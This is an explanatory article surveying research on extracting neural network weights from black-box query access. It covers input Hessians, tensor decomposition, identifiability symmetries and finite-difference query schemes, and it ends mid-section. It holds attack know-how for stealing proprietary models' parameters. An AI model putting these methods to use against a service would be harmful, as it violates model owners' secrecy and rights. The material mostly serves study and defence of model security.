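# Recovering neural network weights from second-order information of outputs: what can be extracted from a black-box model and under what conditions

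## What does it mean to recover a network's weights from its outputs?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many numbers, its weights and biases, which are set during training. A company that trains a network often keeps these numbers secret and only lets customers send inputs and receive outputs. Weight recovery is the problem of working out the numbers from those inputs and outputs. Mathematicians have studied it since the early 1990s, and cryptographers took it up in earnest around 2020. Several methods rely on second-order information, meaning how the output curves as the input changes.

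### The network and its derivatives

The simplest network of interest has one hidden layer. It takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σ v_j φ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of the input and its weight vector w_j, adds its bias b_j and applies the activation function φ. The output weight v_j scales the neuron's contribution to the total. Common choices of φ are ReLU, which is max(z, 0) and has a kink at zero; tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1; and GELU and SiLU, smooth functions similar to ReLU.

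For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons, the first with w = (1, 2), b = 0 and v = 3, and the second with w = (1, −1), b = 1 and v = −2. For the input (1, 1), the first neuron computes 1 + 2 = 3 and contributes 9, the second computes 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and contributes −2, and the output is 7. Plotted over the plane of inputs, f is a surface. The first neuron's contribution is flat on one side of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 0 and a rising ramp on the other. The second adds a falling ramp on one side of the line x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0, so the surface has two folds that cross. With tanh in place of ReLU, each fold becomes a smooth step. Recovery methods exploit the fact that, in both cases, a neuron's contribution changes only along its own weight vector and stays constant at right angles to it.

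A deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next. The number of layers and the number of neurons in each make up the architecture, and the weights and biases are the parameters.

The gradient of f is the list of its d first derivatives, one for each input coordinate. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, and its entry in row i and column k measures how the slope along coordinate i changes as coordinate k changes. For g(x) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂, the gradient is (2x₁ + 3x₂, 3x₁) and the Hessian has rows (2, 3) and (3, 0). These derivatives are taken with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, whereas machine-learning papers often use "Hessian" for the second derivatives of the training error with respect to the weights. For a smooth network with one hidden layer, the input Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices w_j w_jᵀ, one for each neuron,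 so it contains information about the weights.

### What the attacker sees, chooses and knows

With black-box access, someone can send a model inputs and read its answers but cannot look inside it. A query is one input with its answer. Interfaces differ in how much they return. Suppose a classifier's last layer produces the raw outputs 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 for cat, dog, fox and owl. The softmax function, which is usually applied next, exponentiates each number and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03.

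| Access level | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Raw outputs | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1, −1.0 |
| Full probabilities | 0.64, 0.23, 0.10, 0.03 |
| Top few probabilities (here two) | cat 0.64, dog 0.23 |
| Hard label | cat |

This ordering follows *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), which also lists an intermediate level where the service returns the winning label with its score. Each step down the table loses information. Adding 5 to all four raw outputs doesn't change the probabilities, so the full probabilities determine the raw outputs only up to a common shift. The top two probabilities don't show how the remaining 0.13 is split between fox and owl. A hard label gives far less information. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024)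 points out that with two classes it amounts to one bit per query. Attacks exist even with hard labels. But according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), adding the same affine function of the input to every raw output, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no label, so labels alone can't distinguish networks that differ in these ways.

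Most of the literature assumes access to raw outputs and much more. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) explicitly assume that the attacker knows the architecture and that the activation is ReLU, can submit any input, and sees complete outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) also give the attacker the layer sizes and activation function, and keep only the weights and biases secret. Knowing the architecture is perhaps the mildest of these assumptions, since a few designs account for most deployed models. Free choice of inputs and precise raw outputs are stronger assumptions, and many real services allow neither.

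### Recovering parameters and copying behaviour

Model extraction can mean either recovering a network's parameters or building a functional copy. Parameter recovery means finding the weights themselves, up to changes that leave the network's function the same. A functional copy is a model that gives nearly the same outputs as the original, whatever its weights. To make "nearly" precise, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call two models (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of that set. Accurate parameter recovery yields a functional copy, but building a functional copy does not necessarily recover the parameters.

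The standard way to make a functional copy is to collect the target's answers on many inputs and train a new network to reproduce them. Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely such copies match the target. They used a target model to label a set of small pictures of clothing, trained copies on those labels, and repeated the training ten times with random seeds fixed or varied. With no seeds fixed, the copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but only 60.2% of pictures made of random pixels. Giving the copies the same random seeds as the target raised agreement to just 93.7% and 65.7%, because arithmetic on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable.

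Test data fill a tiny part of the input space, and training constrains the function only near the data. Xia and Xu (2025) give a minimal case in *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*. For example, the networks tanh(x₁) and tanh(x₂) both return 0 at the input (0, 0, 1), but at (1, 0, 0) the first returns 0.76 and the second returns 0. More test points would remove this disagreement but leave others. In *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights*, Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues (2021) explain that, at larger scale, a network trained to imitate another can reach a small average error, even zero on the training samples, and still differ significantly at some inputs.

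Networks can differ more in their internal structure than in their outputs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Training from random starting points produced six distinct networks in two families. All six solve the task, but the two families compute different functions. Networks with spare neurons could compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated internal activity. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that draws a skull by mapping pixel coordinates to colours. Every pixel is correct, but the network's internal structure looks nothing like a sensible description of a skull.

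No method recovers every network with a practical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks of width 3k whose output is zero except on a small part of the input space. In the worst case, an attacker needs about pᵏ queries to find that part, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, a network of width 30 would require roughly 10²⁴ queries. Results that show efficient recovery is possible therefore always assume conditions that exclude such networks.

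### What no query can settle

Some ambiguity survives even unlimited queries, because different weights can produce exactly the same function.

**Reordering.** The numbering of neurons is arbitrary. In the two-neuron example above, listing the second neuron first changes the sum from 9 − 2 to −2 + 9, which is still 7. A layer of m neurons has m! orderings, and all of them give the same output for any activation function.

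**Sign flips.** The tanh function is odd, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A neuron with w = 2, b = 1 and v = 3 contributes 3 tanh(2x + 1). Reversing all three signs gives −3 tanh(−2x − 1), which is equal for every x (at x = 0, both are 2.28). For an even function such as φ(z) = z², only the incoming weight and bias change sign, so 3(2x + 1)² becomes 3(−2x − 1)², and both equal 27 at x = 1. Together, reordering and sign flips give a ten-neuron tanh layer 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) equivalent settings.

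**Rescaling.** ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every positive c. The first neuron of the example, with w = (1, 2) and v = 3, contributes 9 at the input (1, 1). With w = (10, 20) and v = 0.3, it still contributes 30 × 0.3 = 9. Any positive scaling factor works, so the equivalent weights form a continuous family, and no experiment can determine the length of a ReLU neuron's weight vector separately from its output weight. Sigmoid and tanh lack this property, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes, so an attacker can hope to recover the lengths for those activations.

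*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), explains that deeper networks have all of these freedoms at each hidden layer.

ReLU, GELU and SiLU share a further, less obvious ambiguity. All three satisfy φ(z) = z + φ(−z), so flipping the sign of one neuron's incoming weights and bias changes the function by a straight-line term. If these terms cancel across several neurons, flipping all of them together leaves the function unchanged. For example, φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + φ(−x₁ − x₂) is the same function as φ(−x₁) + φ(−x₂) + φ(x₁ + x₂). With ReLU, both give 3 at the input (1, 2). Theiss and colleagues call such sets of neurons linear groups. They require an exact alignment between weight vectors, so arbitrarily chosen weights will almost never produce one.

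Redundant neurons make it impossible to determine a network's weights uniquely from its outputs. A neuron with output weight 0 can have any incoming weights without affecting the output, and two otherwise identical neurons with output weights 1 and 2 behave like one with output weight 3. Recovery theorems therefore usually concern irreducible networks, which compute functions that no network with fewer neurons can compute.

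### What the complete function determines

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved that the complete input-output function of a tanh network determines the number of layers, their widths and all weights and biases, with reordering and sign flips as the only ambiguities. The theorem requires, among other conditions, that no weight or bias is zero and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketch the proof, which extends the input to complex values, where tanh has poles (points where it becomes infinite). The poles of tanh(wt + b) lie in a vertical row at real part −b/w, spaced π/|w| apart. For w = 2 and b = 1, the row is at −0.5 and the spacing is about 1.57. The spacing gives the size of w and the position gives the ratio b/w, but flipping the signs of both w and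 b leaves the poles unchanged, so their common sign is undetermined. Poles from later layers cluster around those from earlier ones, and this nested pattern encodes the architecture. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, later removed Fefferman's special conditions, extending the result to every tanh network without redundant neurons. ReLU networks have no equally simple result, because several layers of ReLU neurons can cancel to zero in ways that the simple symmetries do not explain.

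These results do not give an attacker a procedure for recovering the weights. The theorems assume the exact output is known at every input in an infinite set, and the proofs determine the weights using complex-valued inputs, which no interface accepts. Vlačić and Bölcskei explicitly state that they do not address reconstruction.

For smooth networks, finitely many inputs are enough. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that if the activation is analytic, as tanh and SiLU are, almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function, where q is the number of parameters. The two-neuron example has eight parameters, so with tanh activations 17 exact outputs would determine its function. No fixed finite set of inputs works for all ReLU networks, because three neurons can form a narrow tent that fits between the test points and is zero at each of them. But Xia and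 Xu showed that for any particular irreducible ReLU network with one hidden layer, there is a finite set of points, specific to that network, that separates it from all others with the same number of neurons. An attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers might therefore still be able to identify the network. These uniqueness results guarantee that only one function fits the data, but they don't show how to find it or what happens when the outputs contain small errors.

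### Two lines of research

Two groups of researchers have tried to supply the missing procedure for recovering the weights. One group, which includes Fiedler and colleagues, comes from approximation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how to represent functions from limited samples. They work mainly with smooth activations, estimate derivatives of the output from samples, and prove how many samples are enough and how errors spread.

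The other line of research treats the weights as a secret key. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2020 that querying a network with chosen inputs resembles a chosen-plaintext attack, in which a codebreaker has a cipher encrypt selected messages and infers the key from the results. A block cipher alternates secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones, much as a network alternates its weights with a known activation. Ciphers have been designed for decades to resist such attacks, while networks are designed for accuracy. Researchers in this line count the queries and computing time an attack needs, test their attacks on actual networks, and have concentrated on ReLU. The 2020 attack would fail on a smooth activation because it depends on ReLU's kinks. Hasan and Vassilev combine the two approaches, taking the attacker from cryptanalysis and the use of second derivatives from approximation theory.

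## Why do second derivatives of the output reveal the weights?

In the output formula, each weight vector w_j is inside the activation function, combined with the input. By the chain rule, each derivative with respect to the input multiplies neuron j's term by another copy of w_j. First derivatives contain only one copy, so they add the neurons' weight vectors together in a sum that linear algebra cannot separate. The second copy makes this separation possible, provided that the second derivatives are taken at more than one input.

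### The gradient and the Hessian

Start with one neuron, φ(w·x + b). If coordinate i of the input rises by a tiny amount ε, the number inside φ rises by w_i ε, so the neuron's output rises by φ'(w·x + b) w_i ε. The neuron's gradient is therefore the vector w multiplied by the number φ'(w·x + b). Adding up all m neurons with their output weights gives

∇f(x) = Σ v_j φ'(w_j·x + b_j) w_j.

The gradient at one input is a single vector that mixes all the weight vectors together, and gradients at other inputs are different mixtures of the same vectors. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and two neurons. Every gradient then lies in the plane that contains w_1 and w_2, and two gradients are usually enough to find that plane. But the plane contains infinitely many other pairs of vectors that could produce the same gradients with different coefficients. Extracting more information requires comparing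 gradients at neighbouring inputs, and the change in a gradient from one input to the next is a second derivative.

Knowing the span is still useful because it reduces the number of inputs. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples* (Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies, 2018) uses gradients to replace a network on d inputs with an equivalent one on m inputs. By the paper's count, estimating one Hessian takes 501,501 network evaluations when d is 1,000. If the network has ten neurons (m = 10), the reduction lowers this to 66. Finding the ten-dimensional span takes about 10,000 evaluations, but needs to be done only once.

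To get the Hessian, differentiate again. Coordinate i of one neuron's gradient is φ'(w·x + b) w_i, and its derivative along coordinate k is φ''(w·x + b) w_i w_k. The product w_i w_k is the entry in row i and column k of the rank-one matrix w wᵀ. So for the whole network

∇²f(x) = Σ v_j φ''(w_j·x + b_j) w_j w_jᵀ.

The input x affects only the coefficients v_j φ''(w_j·x + b_j), while the matrices w_j w_jᵀ stay the same. The Hessian at each input is therefore a linear combination of the same m matrices, and the task is to recover those matrices from the Hessians.

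Even a perfect separation of the mixtures gives only the direction of each weight vector, up to sign. The matrix w wᵀ doesn't change if w becomes −w. If w becomes ten times longer, w wᵀ grows by a factor of 100, but a coefficient 100 times smaller cancels the change. Further steps are needed to recover the lengths, signs and biases.

### One Hessian has too many decompositions

Take two neurons with w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, and suppose that at some input their coefficients are 2 and 1. The Hessian is

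H_1 = 2 w_1w_1ᵀ + w_2w_2ᵀ, with rows (2.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

The standard way to split a symmetric matrix into rank-one pieces uses its eigenvectors (the vectors that the matrix stretches without turning), but neither eigenvector of H_1 is a weight direction. The eigenvectors are about (0.97, 0.25) and (−0.25, 0.97), with eigenvalues of about 2.48 and 0.52. At most one could have been a weight direction, because a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues always has perpendicular eigenvectors, and these weight vectors aren't perpendicular.

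H_1 can also be split in other ways. For example, aaᵀ + bbᵀ equals H_1 when a = (1.424, 0.566) and b = (0.576, −0.566). Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, calls this the rotation problem. Whenever a matrix is split into two or more rank-one pieces, rotating the pieces into one another gives a new splitting that fits exactly as well, so measuring H_1 more precisely can't show which splitting is correct.

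Statisticians were working with single Hessians of this kind before anyone used them to recover networks. *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1992) proposed plotting data with many input variables and one output along the directions in which the output curves most, which are eigenvectors of the Hessian averaged over the data. Li's method doesn't need to measure derivatives because, when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the average Hessian equals the average of (y − ȳ) x xᵀ by Stein's lemma, where y is the output and ȳ its mean. For y = x₁², the top-left entry is the average of x₁⁴ minus the average of x₁², which is 3 − 1 = 2, the correct second derivative.

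Li's eigenvectors are perpendicular, so they recover the weight directions only if those happen to be perpendicular too. This doesn't matter for plotting, since any two non-parallel vectors in a plane define the same plane. Averaging can also destroy the signal. For a tanh neuron with zero bias, positive curvature on one side cancels negative curvature on the other, so the average Hessian is zero.

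### Two Hessians are enough

Now suppose that at a second input the coefficients are 1 and 3:

H_2 = w_1w_1ᵀ + 3 w_2w_2ᵀ, with rows (2.08, 1.44) and (1.44, 1.92).

On its own, H_2 has the same problem as H_1. But multiplying H_1 by the inverse of H_2 gives

H_1H_2⁻¹, with rows (2, −1.25) and (0, 1/3).

This matrix maps (1, 0) to (2, 0), and (0.6, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.267), which is one third of (0.6, 0.8). So its eigenvectors are w_1 and w_2, and its eigenvalues, 2 and 1/3, are the ratios of the neurons' coefficients in the two Hessians.

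To see why this works in general, put the weight vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix W. Then H_1 = W A Wᵀ and H_2 = W B Wᵀ, where A and B are diagonal matrices that hold the coefficients. If W is invertible and no coefficient in B is zero, the two copies of Wᵀ cancel in the product:

H_1H_2⁻¹ = W A Wᵀ (Wᵀ)⁻¹ B⁻¹ W⁻¹ = W (AB⁻¹) W⁻¹.

Multiplying both sides on the right by W shows that each column w_j is an eigenvector, with the ratio of its two coefficients as the eigenvalue. The product is not symmetric, so its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular.

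The argument works only if the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires m to be at most d. If m is smaller than d, the Hessians have no inverse, but one can either restrict them to the span found from the gradients or use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only on the directions it doesn't flatten. *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025) uses the pseudo-inverse in its version of the algorithm. Networks with more neurons than inputs need more Hessians and other methods.

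The ratios also have to differ. If the coefficients were 2 and 1 at the first input and 4 and 2 at the second, H_2 would be twice H_1, the product would be half the identity matrix, and every vector would be an eigenvector. Nearly equal ratios are almost as bad. With coefficients of 2 and 1 at one input and 2.02 and 1 at the other, the ratios differ by 1%, so a 1% error in either Hessian can hide the difference between the neurons. *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (Goyal, Vempala and Xiao, 2013) proves a general result of this type for two arrays built from the same rank-one parts. The guaranteed running time grows as a power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between ratios. The paper applies the result to separating mixed signals, and the matrices in the simplest case are also Hessians, but of the logarithm of a distribution's Fourier transform.

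The algebra is much older than its use on networks. It is usually called Jennrich's algorithm, after a uniqueness theorem that Harshman published in 1970 and credited to Jennrich. According to *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024), that name is historically wrong for the eigenvector method, which textbooks attribute to later work by Leurgans and colleagues.

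A network with several outputs has several Hessians at a single input, so a second input isn't needed to get a second Hessian. Because each output has its own output weights, these Hessians are different mixtures of the same matrices. Hasan and Vassilev use this, since one set of queries around one input gives the Hessians of all the outputs.

### Where the method fails

**Quadratic activations.** If φ(z) = z², then φ'' equals 2 everywhere, so a single-output network has the same Hessian at every input and there is no second mixture to compare with the first. No other method could recover the weights either, because the function doesn't determine them. With the vectors a and b from the earlier example, the function 2x₁² + (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² is identical to (1.424x₁ + 0.566x₂)² + (0.576x₁ − 0.566x₂)², apart from rounding in the last digit. These two quadratic networks have no weight direction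 in common, yet no query can distinguish them. With several outputs the ambiguity can disappear, because the Hessians of different outputs still differ.

*Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions* (Buhmann and Pinkus, 1999) addresses whether other activations allow the same trick, and does so for a broader class of functions. A ridge function depends on the input x only through a·x for a single direction a, as a neuron does. If r ridge functions with pairwise non-parallel directions add up to zero everywhere, the paper shows that each must be a polynomial of degree at most r − 2. For smooth functions, the proof is to differentiate the sum repeatedly. Differentiating along a direction perpendicular to one of the vectors a removes that vector's term. The r − 1 directions can be chosen to remove every term but one, which leaves a nonzero multiple of that term's derivative of order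 r − 1, so this derivative must be zero.

Suppose two networks with two neurons each compute the same function using four different directions. Subtracting one from the other gives four ridge functions that add up to zero, so each is a polynomial of degree at most 2. The neurons in the quadratic example have degree 2, the highest allowed. A tanh neuron isn't a polynomial of any degree, so none of the four neurons can be a tanh neuron.

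Recovery theorems exclude the quadratic case by assumption. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022) requires, roughly, that Hessians at random inputs vary in m independent ways. Formally, they write each Hessian as one long vector, average the product of that vector with its own transpose over normally distributed inputs, and require the m-th largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix to stay above a fixed positive number. For a single-output quadratic network, this matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the condition fails when m > 1. For other networks, they assume the condition holds and sketch a possible proof, but don't complete it.

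A neuron contributes nothing to the Hessian at inputs where its φ'' is zero. For tanh, this happens when w·x + b = 0. In the network tanh(x₁) + tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), both neurons meet this condition at (0, 0), so the Hessian there is zero. At (0, 1) only the first neuron does, and the Hessian is −0.74 w₂w₂ᵀ, where w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). This happens to help the attacker, because a Hessian with a single term reveals the direction of w₂ directly.

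With an activation like tanh, a random input will almost never make φ'' exactly zero, but it can make φ'' so small that measurement error easily hides the neuron's contribution. When a tanh neuron receives the value 5, for example, its output is nearly flat and φ'' is about 0.0004, some 2,000 times below its peak. Hasan and Vassilev note that looking at more outputs doesn't help, because φ'' at that input multiplies the neuron's contribution to every one of them. The remedy is to probe a different input, but this doesn't work for ReLU, because its φ'' is zero everywhere except at the kink.

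The neurons tanh(x₁ + 1) and tanh(2x₁) have parallel weights, so both contribute multiples of the same matrix, and every Hessian of their sum has rank at most one. The method finds the shared direction but can't tell that two neurons use it. Nearly parallel weights can be separated in principle, but they make W nearly singular, so small errors in the Hessians become large errors in the eigenvectors. The two-Hessian argument also doesn't apply to weight vectors that are linearly dependent without any two being parallel, such as three in a common plane, even if the network has 1,000 inputs.

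### Would third derivatives be better?

One more differentiation adds one more copy of each weight vector. The third derivatives form a three-dimensional array of numbers, a third-order tensor, equal to

∇³f(x) = Σ v_j φ'''(w_j·x + b_j) w_j ⊗ w_j ⊗ w_j,

where the entry of w ⊗ w ⊗ w at position (i, k, l) is w_i w_k w_l. The rotation problem mostly goes away at this order. If the weight vectors are linearly independent and every coefficient is nonzero, the tensor has only one decomposition into m such pieces, so a single input is enough.

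The two-Hessian argument applies here too. As the input moves in a direction p, the Hessian changes at the rate Σ v_j φ'''(w_j·x + b_j)(w_j·p) w_jw_jᵀ, which is another mixture of the matrices w_jw_jᵀ. A second direction q gives a second mixture, and the ratios of the two mixtures' coefficients, (w_j·p)/(w_j·q), are all different for almost any choice of p and q. The third-derivative tensor at a single input therefore contains a whole family of mixtures, whereas the second-order method collects its mixtures from inputs that may be far apart.

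In 1999, Buhmann and Pinkus used a different method to find weight directions from one input, based on derivatives of order 2m − 1, which are third derivatives for two neurons. Take w_1 and w_2 as before and let both coefficients be 1. The third derivatives with zero, one, two and three differentiations along x₂, and the rest along x₁, are 1.216, 0.288, 0.384 and 0.512. Each has the form C_1 r_1ᵏ + C_2 r_2ᵏ, where k is the number of differentiations along x₂ and r_j is the slope of w_j, its second coordinate divided by its first. These four values determine the four unknowns C_1, C_2, r_1 and r_2. The slopes are the roots of r² − (4/3)r = 0, which are 0 and 4/3, so the directions are (1, 0) and (1, 4/3), the second of which is parallel to (0.6, 0.8).

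The method works without knowing the activation function, even if neurons have different ones. But the paper that proposes it describes it as "rather more theoretical than practical". With ten neurons, it would require derivatives of order 19. Estimating such a derivative from outputs spaced 0.1 apart means dividing by 10⁻¹⁹, which turns a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ into an error of 1,000.

In *Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity*, Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar (2015) use derivatives no higher than the third, however many neurons the network has. They wanted to train networks with a guarantee of success and, like Li, work from data. They multiply each observed output by a tensor computed from the probability density of the inputs, then average the products. The result equals the average third derivative, and decomposing it gives the weight directions. This requires a known input density and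 activations whose third derivative doesn't average to zero. The method can succeed where Li's average Hessian fails. For example, the second derivative of tanh vanishes at zero, but its third derivative there is −2, and with zero bias the average third derivative is not zero.

Fornasier and colleagues proved in 2018 that second derivatives suffice to recover linearly independent weights. They collect Hessians from many inputs, find the space of matrices these span, and search it for the rank-one matrices. Janzamin and colleagues had argued that tensors are necessary, because a matrix decomposition identifies only perpendicular components and real weight vectors are rarely perpendicular. Fornasier and colleagues pointed out that this argument is correct for one matrix, but that more than one can be used. Their proof covers both freely chosen inputs and random inputs of known density, so it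 applies in the setting where Janzamin and colleagues had claimed tensors were needed.

They also objected on practical grounds that a method that decomposes a single averaged matrix or tensor has no fallback if that one is badly conditioned, whereas a space of Hessians offers many candidates. The guarantee of Janzamin and colleagues gives a sufficient number of samples proportional to s_max²/s_min⁶, where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest singular values of W. As the weight vectors approach linear dependence, s_min approaches zero. The factor s_max²/s_min⁶ is 25 for the two weight vectors in the example, which are 53 degrees apart, and would be about two million if they were 8 degrees apart. A real run might need far fewer samples than the guarantee requires. The sixth power comes with the third-order method, and the second-order bounds of Fornasier and colleagues also get worse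 as the problem becomes ill-conditioned, though with smaller powers.

For someone who can query the network freely, second derivatives are also more practical to measure than third derivatives. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 picture, a Hessian has 307,720 distinct entries and a third-derivative tensor has about 80.6 million. Each third derivative is also more sensitive to errors in the outputs. Estimating it from outputs a distance h apart requires dividing by h³, whereas a second derivative requires dividing by h², so at h = 0.01 the same output error makes the estimate's error 100 times larger. An attacker could avoid estimating the whole tensor by measuring only how the Hessian changes along two directions, but this requires measuring a few Hessians very close together, where their differences are smallest and errors matter most.

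## How can second derivatives be measured when only outputs are visible?

Where a function bends, its output at a point differs from the average of its outputs at nearby inputs on either side, and the size of that difference is used to estimate the second derivative. This estimate, called a finite difference, requires only the ability to choose inputs and see raw outputs.

### The formulas and their cost

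Let e_i be the input with 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and let h be a small step. Taylor's formula expands the outputs on either side of x as

f(x ± he_i) = f ± h f_i + (h²/2) f_ii ± (h³/6) f_iii + (h⁴/24) f_iiii ± …,

where each subscript i means one derivative along coordinate i, and everything on the right is evaluated at x. Adding the two outputs cancels the odd powers of h. Subtracting 2f(x) and dividing by h² then leaves the diagonal entry of the Hessian, with a small error:

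H_ii ≈ [f(x + he_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − he_i)] / h².

A mixed entry uses the four corners of a square around x:

H_ik ≈ [f(x + he_i + he_k) − f(x + he_i − he_k) − f(x − he_i + he_k) + f(x − he_i − he_k)] / (4h²).

Both formulas are centred, meaning their inputs lie symmetrically around x. For the network tanh(x₁) + tanh(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), the exact Hessian at (0, 1) has rows (−0.267, −0.356) and (−0.356, −0.475). With h = 0.1, the outputs at (0.1, 1), (0, 1) and (−0.1, 1) are 0.79593, 0.66404 and 0.52948. The diagonal formula gives −0.00267/0.01 = −0.267 for the top-left entry, and the mixed formula gives −0.355 for the off-diagonal entries.

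Measuring a full Hessian takes one query at x, two for each of the d diagonal entries, and four for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs of coordinates. The total is 1 + 2d + 4·d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1, which is 8,193 for d = 64 and about 1.2 million for a 28-by-28 image. Other choices of query points need fewer queries.

| Scheme | Queries per Hessian | For d = 64 | Error caused by the step |
|---|---|---|---|
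| Centred, four new inputs per pair | 2d² + 1 | 8,193 | proportional to h² |
| Centred, two new inputs per pair | d² + d + 1 | 4,161 | proportional to h² |
| One-sided | (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 | 2,145 | proportional to h |

The scheme with two new inputs per pair saves queries by reusing outputs from the diagonal entries. The one-sided scheme takes all its steps in the positive direction. Fornasier and colleagues used the one-sided scheme, which gives the counts of 501,501 and 66 evaluations in the previous section. The number of evaluations it needs equals the number of coefficients in a general quadratic function of d variables.

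Special structure can further reduce the number of samples needed. Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, describe the case of a single neuron with only a few large weights. First derivatives along a limited number of directions are then enough to find the weight vector, and the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of d.

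### One set of queries serves every output

Each query to a model with k outputs returns all k numbers, so the same 2d² + 1 queries give k Hessians. They also give the Hessian of any weighted sum of the outputs, because the Hessian of Σ c_r f_r is Σ c_r ∇²f_r. An attacker can choose the weights c_r after making the queries and compute the sum offline. Hasan and Vassilev use 16 such weighted sums, which take 8,193 queries with shared inputs and would take 131,088 if measured separately. Weighted sums add no information beyond the k original Hessians, so an attacker may still need to query a network with few outputs around several inputs.

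The same reasoning applies to a service that returns full probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between two raw outputs, which is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1. The same number of queries therefore yields up to k − 1 independent Hessians.

### Choosing the step

The terms that the formulas leave out cause a truncation error, which is about (h²/12) f_iiii for a diagonal entry. A smaller step reduces this error but amplifies the small errors in the outputs, which exist if only because computers round numbers. Suppose each output is off by at most τ. The diagonal formula gives its three outputs weights of 1, −2 and 1, so their errors can total as much as 4τ, or 4τ/h² after dividing by h². For a mixed entry, the limit is τ/h² with the four-corner formula and 4τ/h² with either of the schemes that need fewer queries.

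In the example, rounding the three outputs to two decimals gives 0.80, 0.66 and 0.53. The estimate becomes 0.01/0.01 = 1, which has the wrong sign and nearly four times the correct magnitude.

With all constants set to one, the total error is h² + τ/h². Its derivative with respect to h is 2h − 2τ/h³, which is zero when h = τ^(1/4). At that step size, each term equals √τ, so the total error is 2√τ.

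| Output error τ | Typical origin, for outputs of size about 1 | Best step | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 64-bit arithmetic | 10⁻⁴ | 2·10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 32-bit arithmetic | 0.018 | 6·10⁻⁴ |
| 5·10⁻⁵ | rounding to four decimals | 0.084 | 0.014 |

Measuring a second derivative therefore loses about half of the correct digits. The figures for 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic are somewhat optimistic, because a network performs many operations and their rounding errors accumulate.

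The constants also matter. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) gives a general formula for the best step, which for a diagonal entry becomes (48τ/|f_iiii|)^(1/4). In the tanh example, f_iiii along x₁ is about 0.26, so with outputs rounded to four decimals the best step is 0.31 rather than 0.084, and the error bound falls to about 0.004. A smaller fourth derivative allows a longer step, which makes the estimate less sensitive to output errors.

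An attacker doesn't know the fourth derivative in advance, but can try several step sizes. Hasan and Vassilev found that recovery from unrounded outputs was poor with steps of 0.003 or less and good at 0.01, and that larger steps gave no consistent improvement. This fits the estimate for 32-bit arithmetic, the default in the software they used. Rounded or noisy outputs required steps of up to 0.3.

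Errors in the Hessians carry over to the weights. Fornasier and colleagues (2022) prove that the error in the weight directions grows at most with the square root of the derivative error. A derivative error of 2·10⁻⁸ could therefore lead to a direction error of about 10⁻⁴, multiplied by constants that depend on the network. Hasan and Vassilev show that, close to the correct solution and under a condition on the network, the direction error is proportional to the error in the Hessians.

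### Learning from random inputs

Someone may have a record of inputs and outputs without being able to choose the inputs. Finite differences are then useless, because random inputs are rarely close together. With 64 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, two inputs are typically about 11 units apart. Averages over many samples can still reveal curvature, through Stein's identity:

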